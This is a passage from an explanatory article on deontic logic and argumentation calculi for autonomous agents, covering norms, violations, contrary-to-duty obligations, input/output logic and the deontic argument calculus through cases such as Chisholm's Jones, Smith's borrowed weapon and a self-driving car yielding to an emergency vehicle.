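# Argumentation calculi for norm violations and ethical scenarios in autonomous agents

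## Norms, violations and the scenarios used to test a logic

Argumentation calculi for norms are formal proof systems that take a written description of a situation and the rules that govern it, and derive arguments about what someone in that situation ought to do. They belong to deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, and borrow from formal argumentation, which models reasoning as a network of arguments, some of which defeat others. *Reasoning With and About Norms in Logical Argumentation* (van Berkel and Strasser, 2022) introduced the deontic argument calculi, the family from which the later systems were developed.

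These systems can be used in autonomous agents such as self-driving cars and assistive robots. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) point out in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* that an agent given a list of rules may be unable to obey them all, but must still choose. A car that cannot satisfy two traffic rules at once has no way to abstain, because staying in its lane is also a choice. A bare list of rules doesn't specify which rule should give way, and often doesn't specify what the agent should do once it has broken one.

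An agent's rules can pass a consistency check before it goes into service and still conflict afterwards. The philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed counting a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which everyone can obey all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* tests this definition on a defence attorney who must keep a client's disclosures secret and must also tell the court when the client commits perjury. The two duties are consistent in Marcus's sense because there is a possible world in which clients never lie under oath, but an attorney whose client has just lied still cannot fulfil both.

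Deontic logicians have studied such situations for decades. In the preface to *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2023), Maranhão, Peterson, Strasser and colleagues complain that the literature on building ethical machines seems to have overlooked most of this work, although the problems bear directly on whether anyone can build such a machine.

### The basic terms

A norm is a conditional rule. Van Berkel and Strasser write it as a pair (a, b), which means "if a is the case, b is obligatory". For example, a library might have the norm (borrowed, returned), which means that if you have borrowed a book, you must return it by the due date. They write a norm with no condition as (⊤, b), where ⊤ stands for a statement that is always true.

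An obligation is what a norm requires once its condition holds. For example, Ann has borrowed a library book, so she must return it. Her obligation depends on what she did at the library, but the norm existed before her visit and will outlast it. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, suggest that the most striking feature of traditional deontic logic is that it represents obligations and permissions but not the norms they come from.

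Detachment is the step from a norm and its condition to an obligation. In factual detachment, the condition is a fact. For example, if a library requires borrowers to return their books and Ann has borrowed one, she must return it. Deontic detachment applies when the condition is itself an obligation. Suppose the library also requires anyone who returns a book to sign a register. Ann ought to return her book, so she ought to sign, even though she has not returned it yet.

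A violation occurs when an obligation is in force and nobody does what it requires, as when Ann borrows a book and still has it after the due date. Engesser and Ciabattoni express this as a conjunction: the norm exists, its condition is true, and its content is false. For a prohibition, the content must be true instead. If Ann never borrowed anything, the condition is false, so she violates nothing.

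A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when someone violates another obligation. Without such obligations, an agent has no instructions for what to do after it has done something wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives several examples, including Ann's duty to pay a fine if the book is not back by the due date and the duty to apologise to a friend you have hurt. It notes that such duties are common in our thinking about punishment, compensation and damage control.

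An exception is a case where a norm does not apply even though its usual condition holds. For example, drivers must keep to the right, but a driver who is overtaking may use the left. Exceptions make conclusions defeasible, which means a reasoner may have to withdraw them when it gets new information.

Exceptions and violations are easy to confuse because in both cases the behaviour departs from the norm. Pigozzi and van der Torre separate them using a set of holiday-cottage rules from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot. There ought to be no fence around the cottage. If there is a fence, it ought to be white. If the cottage is close to a cliff, there ought to be a fence. An owner who puts up a white fence away from a cliff violates the first rule but follows the second, while an owner who puts up the same fence close to a cliff violates nothing. A logic cannot distinguish these cases if all it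 can derive is that there is a fence and the no-fence rule is not in force.

A dilemma is a situation in which the applicable norms cannot all be obeyed and nothing yet determines which takes priority. For example, you have promised one friend to attend a meeting and another friend to stay away from it, and neither promise outweighs the other.

### Three test cases

Deontic logicians test a new system on short scenarios where most people agree on the right answer, or at least on which answers are wrong. Three of these scenarios cover most of what the argumentation calculi have to handle.

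The oldest scenario is Roderick Chisholm's, published in 1963. Jones ought to go and help her neighbours. If she goes, she ought to tell them she is coming, and if she does not go, she ought not to tell them. She does not go. The expected answer is that Jones ought not to tell them. With h for "Jones goes to help" and t for "Jones tells them", van Berkel and Strasser encode the story as one fact, ¬h ("not h"), and three norms: (⊤, h), (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t).

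In the second case, Smith has borrowed a weapon from a colleague and ought to return it. Smith also ought to prevent crime, and knows that the colleague is planning to commit one with the weapon. The case has two norms, (⊤, r) for returning the weapon and (⊤, p) for preventing the crime, and no further facts. The constraint ¬(r ∧ p) states that Smith cannot do both, and the derived obligations must be consistent with it.

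The story comes from Book I of Plato's *Republic*, where the owner of the weapon is a friend who has gone out of his mind. Socrates holds that protecting people from harm takes priority in this case, and few readers disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dilemmas reports that many philosophers therefore classify it as a conflict and not as a genuine dilemma. But the encoded version does not rank preventing crime above returning property, so it is a dilemma until somebody adds that ranking. A ranking of norms would not resolve every such case. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a concentration camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. Both obligations come from the same norm, to save one's child, so ranking norms cannot decide between them.

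The third case comes from Engesser and Ciabattoni. An autonomous car must move to the right if an emergency vehicle approaches from behind, but it must not do so if there is a cyclist on that side. With e for the emergency vehicle, c for the cyclist and m for moving right, the norms are (e, m) and (c, ¬m). Both conditions hold in this scenario, and Engesser and Ciabattoni want the car to stay where it is. Without the cyclist, they want it to move right.

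Unlike in the two older cases, the car here may not know whether the cyclist is there. Engesser and Ciabattoni distinguish a norm that forbids moving right when the car believes there is a cyclist from one that forbids it when the car cannot rule one out. If the sensor data is inconclusive, only the second norm forbids the move. They also show that a designer can remove the conflict by changing a norm's condition. If the first norm requires the car to make way only when it believes an emergency vehicle is behind it and has ruled out a cyclist, the conditions of the two norms cannot both hold, so no priority is needed. This works well for two norms, but in a whole traffic code every norm would have to mention the circumstances of every norm it might conflict with, which seems hard for a designer to manage.

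Even if the car is right to stay put, it may still be violating a norm. If the cyclist's presence creates an exception to the duty to make way, the car violates nothing by staying put. If both duties remain in force and one is more serious, staying put is a justified violation, and the car may owe something for it. Engesser and Ciabattoni take the second view and count the unmet duty against staying put.

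### Standard deontic logic and the case of Jones

Researchers usually measure these cases against standard deontic logic, which adds one operator, O, to propositional logic. O(p) reads "it is obligatory that p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the logic's distinctive principles. Axiom K, O(p→q) → (O(p)→O(q)), means that if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is the consequent. Axiom D, ¬(O(p) ∧ O(¬p)), rules out p and ¬p both being obligatory. The rule of necessitation makes every theorem obligatory. The system is the modal logic KD, named after the two axioms.

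Its semantics uses possible worlds. From the standpoint of any world, at least one world is acceptable, and O(p) is true if p holds in all the acceptable worlds. The existence of an acceptable world guarantees axiom D, since if O(p) and O(¬p) were both true, p and ¬p would both have to hold in that world. The system does not allow p to be inferred from O(p), so O(p) ∧ ¬p, which describes a violation, is consistent. The logic can therefore represent that Jones ought to help and does not, but it has difficulty with what she ought to do next.

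The most literal translation of Chisholm's four sentences gives the first four lines below, and the rest follows.

1. O(h): Jones ought to go.
2. O(h→t): it ought to be that, if she goes, she tells them.
3. ¬h→O(¬t): if she does not go, she ought not to tell them.
4. ¬h: she does not go.
5. O(h)→O(t), from line 2 by axiom K.
6. O(t), from lines 1 and 5.
7. O(¬t), from lines 3 and 4.
8. O(t) ∧ O(¬t), from lines 6 and 7, which contradicts axiom D.

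Four sentences that plainly describe a possible afternoon have turned out inconsistent.

Lines 2 and 3 put the O in different places, and the contradiction disappears if we write the second norm in the same form as the third, as h→O(t). Jones does not go, so we can no longer derive O(t). But the arrow is the material conditional of propositional logic, which is true whenever its condition is false, so h→O(t) follows from ¬h alone. That makes the norm about telling the neighbours a trivial consequence of Jones staying at home, although in the story it is a separate piece of information.

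With the material conditional, ¬h implies h→O(x) for any x. So if Jones does not go, it is also true that if she goes, she ought to set fire to her neighbours' house. Engesser and Ciabattoni therefore reject the material conditional for representing norms, and build conditional norms into their language as separate expressions.

The remaining option is to write the third norm in the form of the second, as O(¬h→¬t). That formula follows from O(h). The statement h→(¬h→¬t) is a tautology, so necessitation makes it obligatory, and axiom K then takes us from O(h) to O(¬h→¬t). The contrary-to-duty norm now adds nothing to the primary duty. No combination escapes:

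| Second norm | Third norm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(h→t) | ¬h→O(¬t) | Contradiction with axiom D |
| h→O(t) | ¬h→O(¬t) | Second norm follows from ¬h |
| O(h→t) | O(¬h→¬t) | Third norm follows from O(h) |
| h→O(t) | O(¬h→¬t) | Both norms are redundant |

The second row is also defective because it yields both O(h) and O(¬t). Standard deontic logic combines these into O(h ∧ ¬t), which means that Jones ought to go and help without telling anyone. No reader would draw that conclusion from the story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this kind of result as "pragmatic oddity".

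Dropping axiom D while keeping the literal translation does not solve the problem, though some philosophers think there are real moral dilemmas and would welcome the change. Without D one can still derive both O(t) and O(¬t), and Jones's situation does not look like a dilemma. Worse, everything else becomes obligatory too. For any x, t→(¬t→x) is a tautology, so necessitation and axiom K lead from O(t) to O(¬t→x), and a second use of K, with O(¬t), leads to O(x). After one missed duty, an agent that reasoned this way would conclude that it was obliged to do every action and its opposite.

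Putting dates on the obligations removes much of the conflict in many contrary-to-duty stories, because the violation comes before the repair. For example, you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, you do not turn up, and you apologise on Saturday. Pigozzi and van der Torre grant this, but they point to another example, from Prakken and Sergot, in which dates do not help. There ought to be no dog. If there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign. If there is no dog, there ought to be no sign. There is a dog. All of this holds at the same moment, and the same contradiction appears.

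Detachment better explains the problem. A formula such as ¬h→O(¬t) permits only factual detachment, and one such as O(h→t) permits only deontic detachment. The Jones story seems to require both, but using both without restriction produces both O(t) and O(¬t). Logicians therefore disagree about which to keep.

Those who keep factual detachment have to deal with James Forrester's example of the gentle murderer, in which Doe ought to kill his mother gently if he kills her. If Doe is going to kill her, unrestricted factual detachment gives him an obligation to kill her gently, even though he could still refrain from killing her. Those who keep deontic detachment have to explain the point of a conditional obligation if its condition can come true and still nothing follows, a question raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontic logic. Many of them answer with a compromise,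 under which a fact triggers an obligation only once it is settled and the agent can no longer change it. That seems right for Jones if the afternoon is over, but it is less clear for an agent that could still turn round and go.

### Why a dilemma is a contradiction

The second failure of standard deontic logic is that it cannot consistently represent dilemmas. In the simplest kind, the same act is both required and forbidden, as with the two promises about the meeting. This gives O(p) and O(¬p), which are inconsistent under axiom D.

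Smith's case needs one more step, because returning the weapon (r) and preventing the crime (p) exclude each other only in the circumstances, not logically. The premises are O(r), O(p) and the statement that r and p cannot both happen, so p necessitates ¬r. If whatever an obligatory act necessitates is also obligatory, then O(¬r) follows from O(p), which together with O(r) contradicts axiom D.

A contradiction also follows without D. If Smith ought to do r and ought to do p, then Smith ought to do both, so O(r ∧ p). If "ought" implies "can", then Smith can do both, but by assumption Smith cannot.

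A defender of dilemmas can block either argument by rejecting one of its principles, and philosophers have tried rejecting each one. The second argument has received most of the attention, perhaps because Bernard Williams wrote an influential paper about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dilemmas makes a good case that the first argument is stronger because its principles are much harder to deny.

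Someone designing an agent can leave open the philosophical question of whether genuine dilemmas exist, because norms written by different people at different times will conflict either way. A reasoner that treats such a conflict as a contradiction either stops or, by the argument about x above, can derive any conclusion. The agent must be able to keep both norms, detect that they conflict, and continue reasoning about everything the conflict does not affect.

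### Arguments and attacks

The argumentation calculi address both failures by treating norms as distinct objects, so a norm can remain in the code of rules even when a reasoner concludes that it cannot be applied in the current situation. This treatment of norms comes from input/output logic, a family of logics in which norms turn facts into obligations.

The basic expression in these systems is the sequent, written "reasons ⇒ conclusion", which logicians have long used to track which assumptions a result depends on. Van Berkel and Strasser read each derived sequent as an argument in which the reasons on the left support the conclusion on the right. They also label each statement as a fact, an obligation or a constraint, to distinguish the factual report "Jones does not help" from the obligation "Jones ought not to help".

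In Jones's case the norms support three arguments for obligations:

- the fact ¬h, the norm (¬h, ¬t) ⇒ Jones ought not to tell
- the norm (⊤, h) ⇒ Jones ought to help
- the norms (⊤, h) and (h, t) ⇒ Jones ought to tell

The last of these uses deontic detachment, and it conflicts with the first. One way to represent the conflict is rebuttal, in which arguments with opposite conclusions attack each other. Here, rebuttal would produce a stand-off, with no indication of what is wrong with either argument.

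Van Berkel and Strasser use a different kind of attack, the undercut, which goes for one of the reasons. Since the question is what Jones should do given that she is not going, they impose the constraint that her obligations must be consistent with ¬h. The norm (⊤, h) would produce an obligation to help, which is inconsistent with that constraint. This yields a further argument:

- the constraint ¬h ⇒ the norm (⊤, h) cannot be applied

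The inapplicability argument attacks every argument that has (⊤, h) among its reasons. Since nothing attacks it in turn, it defeats both the argument that Jones ought to help and the argument that she ought to tell, which relies on the same norm. The argument that she ought not to tell doesn't use (⊤, h), so it stands, and this is the intended answer. The system also provides an explanation of why the rival conclusion fails, which a list of derivable obligations does not.

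The conclusions are now consistent, but they no longer include the obligation to help, which is the one Jones violated. Pigozzi and van der Torre object generally to methods that restore consistency by removing norms, because it is unclear how a reasoner that no longer derives a duty can represent a breach of it.

In the Smith scenario, Smith cannot both return the weapon and prevent the crime, so each norm is an equally good reason to hold that the other cannot be applied. The two resulting inapplicability arguments attack each other, and each also attacks the obligation the other protects. Two positions are therefore defensible, one in which Smith returns the weapon and one in which Smith prevents the crime. This avoids a contradiction but doesn't settle what Smith should do.

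## Deriving obligations from conditional norms

To argue that a norm is inapplicable, a reasoner must first work out what obligations the norm would produce. The argumentation calculi take their method for doing this from input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000.

### Why norms are pairs

*What is Input/Output Logic?* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2007) starts from the widely accepted philosophical view that norms, unlike declarative sentences such as "Ann has returned the book", are neither true nor false. People can obey or break a norm, or judge it by other norms, as when someone calls a law immoral. Most deontic logics nevertheless negate norms, join them with "and" and "or", and use possible worlds to give them truth values. Walter Dubislav and Jørgen Jørgensen had noticed this mismatch decades earlier, to little effect.

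Makinson and van der Torre write a norm as a pair (a, b) and keep it out of the language of formulas, so no connective applies to it. They describe logic as the "secretarial assistant" of a set of norms. Logic prepares the facts before the norms are applied and unpacks the output.

The simplest version has three steps. Let F be the facts and N the norms. Cn(X) stands for everything that follows from X in classical logic, and N(X) for the contents of all norms whose conditions are in X. Then:

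out₁(N, F) = Cn(N(Cn(F)))

To derive obligations from conditional norms, one works out what follows from the facts, collects the contents of every norm whose condition is among those consequences, and then works out what follows from the collected contents. For example, suppose a library's norm says that anyone who borrows a book must return it. If Ann borrowed a book on a Tuesday, it follows that she borrowed a book, so she must return it.

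A norm written as a pair (a, b) behaves differently from the conditional a→b. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, gives the example of a norm against killing, (⊤, ¬k), and the fact k, that someone has killed. If we write the norm as ⊤→¬k, it contradicts the fact, and every formula follows. In input/output logic, k is input and ¬k is output, so they don't produce a contradiction unless we also require the output to be consistent with the input.

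### The derivation rules

Makinson and van der Torre also characterise the output by rules that derive new pairs from old ones. A sentence x is obligatory if the rules yield some pair (a, x) whose condition a follows from the facts.

| Rule | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening the input (SI) | From (a, x) to (b, x), if b entails a | Borrowers must return their books, so borrowers in a hurry must return them |
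| Weakening the output (WO) | From (a, x) to (a, y), if x entails y | Borrowers must return their books undamaged, so they must return them |
| Conjunction (AND) | From (a, x) and (a, y) to (a, x ∧ y) | Borrowers must return their books and must keep them dry, so they must do both |
| Reasoning by cases (OR) | From (a, x) and (b, x) to (a ∨ b, x) | Students must carry a card and so must staff, so anyone who is one or the other must carry a card |
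| Chaining (CT) | From (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y) to (a, y) | Borrowers must return their books, and borrowers who return them must sign the register, so borrowers must sign |
| Throughput (ID) | (a, a), from no premises | Ann borrowed a book, so "Ann borrowed a book" is part of the output |

A further rule, T, supplies the pair (⊤, ⊤), which puts every tautology in the output.

Chaining is deontic detachment in the form of a rule. Reasoning by cases matters when the facts are incomplete, such as when a doorkeeper knows that a visitor is either a student or a member of staff but does not know which.

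Weakening has an awkward consequence that Alf Ross described in 1941. If you ought to post a letter, then you ought to post it or burn it, and you could satisfy the second obligation by burning it. The standard input/output systems allow this inference. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, avoid it by attaching to a norm a list of conclusions that the norm is not allowed to support.

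Unlike the other options, throughput copies facts into the output. If we read the output as a list of obligations, throughput makes it obligatory that Jones does not help, merely because she doesn't. Makinson and van der Torre concentrate on systems without throughput for this kind of application.

### The four standard systems

All four systems contain T, SI, WO and AND, and they differ in whether they add OR, CT or both. An example adapted from Steen shows the effect. The organisers of an outdoor party must put up a tent if it rains and a windbreak if it is windy. If they put up either one, they must tell the caretaker. The last two columns give their obligations when they know it is both raining and windy, and when they know only that it is raining or windy.

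| System | Added rules | Rain and wind | Rain or wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-minded (out₁) | None | Tent, windbreak | Nothing |
| Basic (out₂) | OR | Tent, windbreak | Tent or windbreak |
| Reusable (out₃) | CT | Tent, windbreak, caretaker | Nothing |
| Basic reusable (out₄) | OR and CT | Tent, windbreak, caretaker | Tent or windbreak, caretaker |

"Nothing" here means nothing beyond tautologies. The simple-minded system does not derive the obligation concerning the caretaker, because putting up a tent is an obligation in this example and not yet a fact.

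Each system has a counterpart with throughput, but the basic and basic reusable systems coincide once throughput is added, which leaves seven distinct systems. Makinson and van der Torre show that this merged system, the strongest of the seven, collapses into classical logic, with every norm (a, b) behaving as the conditional a→b. A designer who wants both OR and ID therefore ends up with the material conditional again, along with the contradiction in the killing example.

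### Restricting the norms

None of these systems handles Jones's case as it stands. The reusable system yields h, t and ¬t, so its output is inconsistent and contains every sentence. The simple-minded system can't chain norms, so it never derives t, but its output includes h ∧ ¬t, an obligation to help without telling, which is known as the pragmatic oddity.

Nor is chaining always to blame. Makinson and van der Torre adapt the cottage rules so that there must be neither a fence (f) nor a dog (d), and if there is a dog, there must be both a fence and a warning sign (w). The norms are (⊤, ¬(f ∨ d)) and (d, f ∧ w), and there is a dog. The output rightly contains f and w, but it also contains ¬f, in two steps:

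1. (⊤, ¬f), from (⊤, ¬(f ∨ d)) by WO.
2. (d, ¬f), from line 1 by SI.

SI carries the ban on fences into a situation where someone has already broken the rule. Dropping SI would avoid this, but Makinson and van der Torre find that too heavy-handed. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, explains that obligations would be little use as guides to action if they did not carry over to more specific situations. For example, a child who hears "do not eat with your fingers" assumes that this covers asparagus too, unless told otherwise.

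Constrained input/output logic keeps the derivation rules unchanged and restricts which norms are used. Given any set of constraints C, it selects the maximal consistent families, which are the subsets of N whose output is consistent with C and to which no further norm can be added without losing that consistency. If C is empty, the output only has to be consistent with itself, and if C contains the facts, it also has to be consistent with them.

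When several families yield different outputs, the reasoner needs a policy for combining them. A sceptical reasoner accepts an obligation if every family yields it, and a credulous reasoner accepts it if at least one does. Smith's case has two families, one containing the norm to return the weapon and the other the norm to prevent the crime. A credulous reasoner accepts each duty but not a duty to do both, while a sceptical reasoner accepts only that Smith ought to do one or the other.

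Piazza and Sabatini defend credulous reasoning about norms, arguing that sceptical reasoning would rule out viable obligations too early. Credulous reasoning is a reasonable way to list the duties that bear on Smith, but an agent in Smith's place can't act on that list as it stands.

### Jones's families

For Jones, van Berkel and Strasser use the reusable system, with F = {¬h} and the norms (⊤, h), (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t). Suppose first that C is empty. All three norms together yield both t and ¬t, but any two of them are consistent, so there are three families:

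| Family | Obligations |
|---|---|
| (⊤, h), (h, t) | h and t |
| (⊤, h), (¬h, ¬t) | h and ¬t |
| (h, t), (¬h, ¬t) | ¬t |

Neither credulous nor sceptical reasoning gives the expected answer. A credulous reasoner accepts h, t and ¬t, because each follows from at least one family. A sceptical reasoner accepts only h ∨ ¬t and its consequences, so Jones ought either to help or not to tell.

Now let C = {¬h}. As in the argument version of the case, this rules out (⊤, h). The other two norms can stay, which leaves a single family:

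| Family | Obligations |
|---|---|
| (h, t), (¬h, ¬t) | ¬t |

The norm (h, t) remains because it causes no conflict. Its condition, h, is not a fact and no remaining norm produces it, so the norm adds nothing to the output. Because there is only one family, the sceptical and credulous answers are both that Jones ought not to tell. The duty to help is again missing from the output.

Putting the facts into C is a substantive choice. Makinson and van der Torre suggest that it may be right to cut back the norms if a fact is unalterable, but not if it is true but could still change. If Jones could still set off, an agent advising her would do better to leave ¬h out of C, but it would then have three families to deal with again.

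Makinson and van der Torre also doubt their own construction because the families depend on how the norms are worded. In the cottage case with C = {d}, the only family is {(d, f ∧ w)}, so the owner must put up a fence and a sign. If we split the ban on fences and dogs into two norms, (⊤, ¬f) and (⊤, ¬d), there are two families, one of which forbids the fence. The two wordings forbid the same things, but a sceptical reasoner derives the duty to put up a fence only from the original wording.

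The method can also remove too much. Suppose the cottage's only rule is the norm (⊤, ¬(f ∨ d)) and there is a dog. The method discards the whole norm, including the ban on fences, although nobody has put up a fence. Splitting every norm into its smallest parts beforehand would save the ban, but Makinson and van der Torre say that this "looks suspiciously like hacking". This is a practical problem for someone writing rules for an agent, because a change of wording that seems purely editorial can change which obligations the agent derives.

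Keeping as many norms as the constraint allows doesn't always yield the largest set of obligations. Take the norms (a, x), (x, y) and (y, ¬a), with a as both fact and constraint. Chaining all three yields ¬a, which violates the constraint, so the reasoner must drop one. It derives x and y if it drops the third norm, only x if it drops the second, and nothing if it drops the first. A sceptical reasoner accepts only obligations that follow in all three cases, so it derives nothing.

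Constraints also make the computation harder. Steen reports that, without them, checking whether a sentence is obligatory is coNP-complete, as hard as checking whether a formula is a tautology. With constraints, the problem rises to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy for both sceptical and credulous reasoning.

Steen's prototype program, *rio*, derives obligations through a series of satisfiability checks, for which good solvers already exist. Most earlier procedures could only check a proposed sentence, but *rio* returns a finite list from which all the obligations in force follow, so an agent in a new situation doesn't have to guess its duties one at a time. Farjami and Pasetto (2026) instead automate constrained input/output logic by encoding it in higher-order logic, a richer language with automated tools available.

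### What the families leave unexplained

Van Berkel and Strasser identify two gaps in this method. One is that a family does not include the reason a norm is missing from it. In Jones's case, (⊤, h) is absent because it clashes with her not going, but we had to work that out ourselves, since the family is only a set of the two other norms. This is a small inconvenience with three norms, but with a traffic code, a list of the norms that dropped out would be little help to someone asking why the car did not make way.

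The other gap concerns the derivations. This is how the rules produce a duty to help and tell:

1. (h, t), a given norm.
2. (⊤ ∧ h, t), from line 1 by SI.
3. (⊤, h), a given norm.
4. (⊤, t), from lines 3 and 2 by CT.
5. (⊤, h ∧ t), from lines 3 and 4 by AND.

The derivation shows that the last pair follows from the norms. But that pair is just another conditional norm, which nobody issued, and the derivation doesn't explain what Jones wanted to know, which is why she has to help and tell. Van Berkel and Strasser designed the deontic argument calculus to address both gaps, and they prove that its results agree with those of the maximal families.

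Van Berkel and Strasser's result and more recent work provide a proof theory for constrained input/output logic, so Steen's description of it as having no known proof theory, which cites an earlier publication, is out of date. *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas, 2023) provides calculi suited to automated proof search, but only for the unconstrained logics. *Nonmonotonic and normative reasoning* (Sabatini, 2025) covers the whole constrained family.

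Sabatini turns each norm into an inference rule, so that (a, b) allows a step from a in the input to b in the output. Each step also adds an antisequent, a statement that something is *not* derivable, which here means that the output must not contradict the constraints. Labels record which norms the derivation has used. A finished derivation is a proof if the contents of those norms satisfy the antisequents. Otherwise, Sabatini calls it a "paraproof".

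In the Jones example with C = {¬h}, the derivation of ¬t uses only (¬h, ¬t) and passes the check. The derivation of t uses (⊤, h) and (h, t), whose contents entail h, which contradicts C, so it is a paraproof. The failed derivation shows which norms were involved and which constraint they broke, which narrows the gap about missing norms. However, it doesn't identify (⊤, h) as the norm responsible. The calculi also match only credulous output, so a proof shows that some family supports the duty but not that every family does.

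Piazza and Sabatini's calculus includes more of the explanation in the proof itself. Each sequent has a list of statements that the reasons must entail and a list of statements that they must not entail. One of their examples is the rule that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, the small leather boxes worn in Jewish prayer, unless it is night. "It is night" goes on the second list, so the finished proof shows what would make the duty lapse. They developed the calculus for a system based on default logic, a related formalism for rules with exceptions, and leave extending it to constrained input/output logic for future work.

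## Building arguments for duties and against norms

The deontic argument calculus (DAC) of van Berkel and Strasser leaves norms unchanged, whereas input/output logic derives new norms from old ones. DAC's rules change only facts, obligations and constraints, and a finished argument lists the original norms among its reasons. The calculus can also state that a norm is inapplicable and derive that statement from reasons, like any other conclusion.

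### Labels and norms

Every ordinary sentence in the calculus has one of three labels. If r stands for "Ann returns the book", then rᶠ means that she does return it, rᵒ means that she ought to return it, and rᶜ means that her obligations must be consistent with her returning it. The same sentence can appear under several labels. For example, "Jones stays at home" appears both as the fact (¬h)ᶠ and as the constraint (¬h)ᶜ.

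Most deontic logics would use an operator such as O here. In *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, van Berkel (2023) uses labels mainly to stay close to input/output logic, which has no such operator, while still showing the role of each sentence. An operator is part of a formula, so one can negate it, nest it or combine it with other formulas. A label applies to a whole sentence, and no formula mixes labels, so a user can't write "either Ann returned the book or she ought to return it". But labels also remove the question of where to put the O in Jones's norms, which caused trouble in standard deontic logic. The norm (h, t) has no label, and the rules determine what it produces.

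The language also includes norms, but negation is the only operation allowed on them. The expression ¬(a, b) means that the norm (a, b) cannot be applied in the current situation. It does not mean that the norm is false or repealed, or that b is forbidden. This negation seems compatible with Makinson and van der Torre's view that norms have no truth value, because it makes a claim about the norm, and that claim can be true or false.

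An argument has a finite set of reasons on the left of the arrow and at most one conclusion on the right. If the right side is empty, the reasons are inconsistent.

### The rules

In the table, X and Y are sets of reasons, and Z is a conclusion or nothing.

| Rule | From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | A valid sequent of ordinary logic | The same sequent, labelled | One label throughout |
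| Taut | Nothing | ⇒ (⊤, ⊤) | None |
| Detach | Nothing | aᶠ, (a, b) ⇒ bᵒ | None |
| TP | Nothing | aᶠ ⇒ aᵒ | None |
| R-C | X ⇒ aᵒ | X, (¬a)ᶜ ⇒ | None |
| R-N | X, (a, b) ⇒ | X ⇒ ¬(a, b) | None |
| L-CT | aᶠ, X ⇒ Z | aᵒ, X ⇒ Z | X includes a norm |
| L-OR | X, aᶠ ⇒ Z and Y, bᶠ ⇒ Z | X, Y, (a ∨ b)ᶠ ⇒ Z | X and Y each include a norm, unless TP is available |
| Cut | X ⇒ a and a, Y ⇒ Z | X, Y ⇒ Z | a is any labelled sentence, norm or negated norm |

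Ax adds an ordinary logic to the calculus, such as classical or intuitionistic logic. For example, r ⇒ r ∨ p is valid, so the calculus has rᶠ ⇒ (r ∨ p)ᶠ and rᵒ ⇒ (r ∨ p)ᵒ. Each sequent from Ax uses the same label throughout, so Ax never derives an obligation from a fact. But it allows Ross's paradox, in which an obligation to post a letter implies an obligation to post it or burn it.

Detach does lead from facts to obligations. If b stands for "Ann has borrowed a book", the library's norm gives bᶠ, (b, r) ⇒ rᵒ. The fact has to match the norm's condition exactly, but Ax and Cut let us start from any fact that implies the condition. Suppose all we know is that Ann borrowed a book on a Tuesday. Ax derives b from this, and Cut joins that derivation to the argument from Detach. Input/output logic would need the rule for strengthening the input, which creates a new norm about borrowing on Tuesdays.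 In DAC, the norm stays the same and the reasoning is applied to the facts. Weakening and conjunction work the same way, except that the reasoning is applied to the obligations.

Taut supplies the empty norm (⊤, ⊤), which makes tautologies obligatory. TP is throughput, which turns every fact into an obligation.

L-CT handles deontic detachment by letting an obligation take the place of a fact. If s stands for "Ann signs the register", Detach gives rᶠ, (r, s) ⇒ sᵒ, which applies only once she has returned the book. L-CT turns this into rᵒ, (r, s) ⇒ sᵒ, so it is enough that she ought to return it. L-CT applies only if X includes a norm. Without this condition, it would turn rᶠ ⇒ rᶠ, which Ax yields, into rᵒ ⇒ rᶠ, so that everything obligatory would be true. The condition prevents this because, as van Berkel proves, an argument for a fact never has a norm among its reasons.

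The rule L-OR allows reasoning by cases. Let u mean that a visitor is a student, v that the visitor is a member of staff, and k that the visitor carries a card. L-OR combines uᶠ, (u, k) ⇒ kᵒ and vᶠ, (v, k) ⇒ kᵒ into (u ∨ v)ᶠ, (u, k), (v, k) ⇒ kᵒ. A doorkeeper who doesn't know whether the visitor is a student or a member of staff can still justify the duty to carry a card by citing the two actual norms. Reasoning by cases about facts alone doesn't need L-OR, because Ax already covers it.

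The cut rule joins two arguments by removing an intermediate conclusion. Most sequent systems also have a weakening rule, which lets one add any reason to a valid argument. Van Berkel and Strasser leave it out because an explanation of why Ann must return her book should not include irrelevant reasons, such as parking regulations.

Irrelevant reasons can enter an argument even when the calculus leaves out weakening. Suppose borrowers must also keep their books dry (d). The calculus derives rᵒ from one norm and dᵒ from the other. Ax gives rᵒ, dᵒ ⇒ rᵒ, and two uses of Cut then give bᶠ, (b, r), (b, d) ⇒ rᵒ. The norm about keeping the book dry is then among the reasons for returning it. Van Berkel therefore adds a rule that removes an argument if some of its reasons alone are enough for the same conclusion. The rule can't simplify the facts themselves, so if the knowledge base contains the single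 fact "Ann borrowed a book and it was raining", the rain stays in the argument.

Every version of the calculus includes the rules Ax, Detach, R-C, R-N and Cut. A designer can include or omit each of the other four rules, which gives sixteen possible calculi.

### From a clash to a reason against a norm

R-C and R-N have no counterpart among the derivation rules of input/output logic. If a fire has destroyed Ann's book, her obligations must be consistent with her not returning it.

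1. bᶠ, (b, r) ⇒ rᵒ, by Detach.
2. bᶠ, (b, r), (¬r)ᶜ ⇒, from line 1 by R-C.
3. bᶠ, (¬r)ᶜ ⇒ ¬(b, r), from line 2 by R-N.

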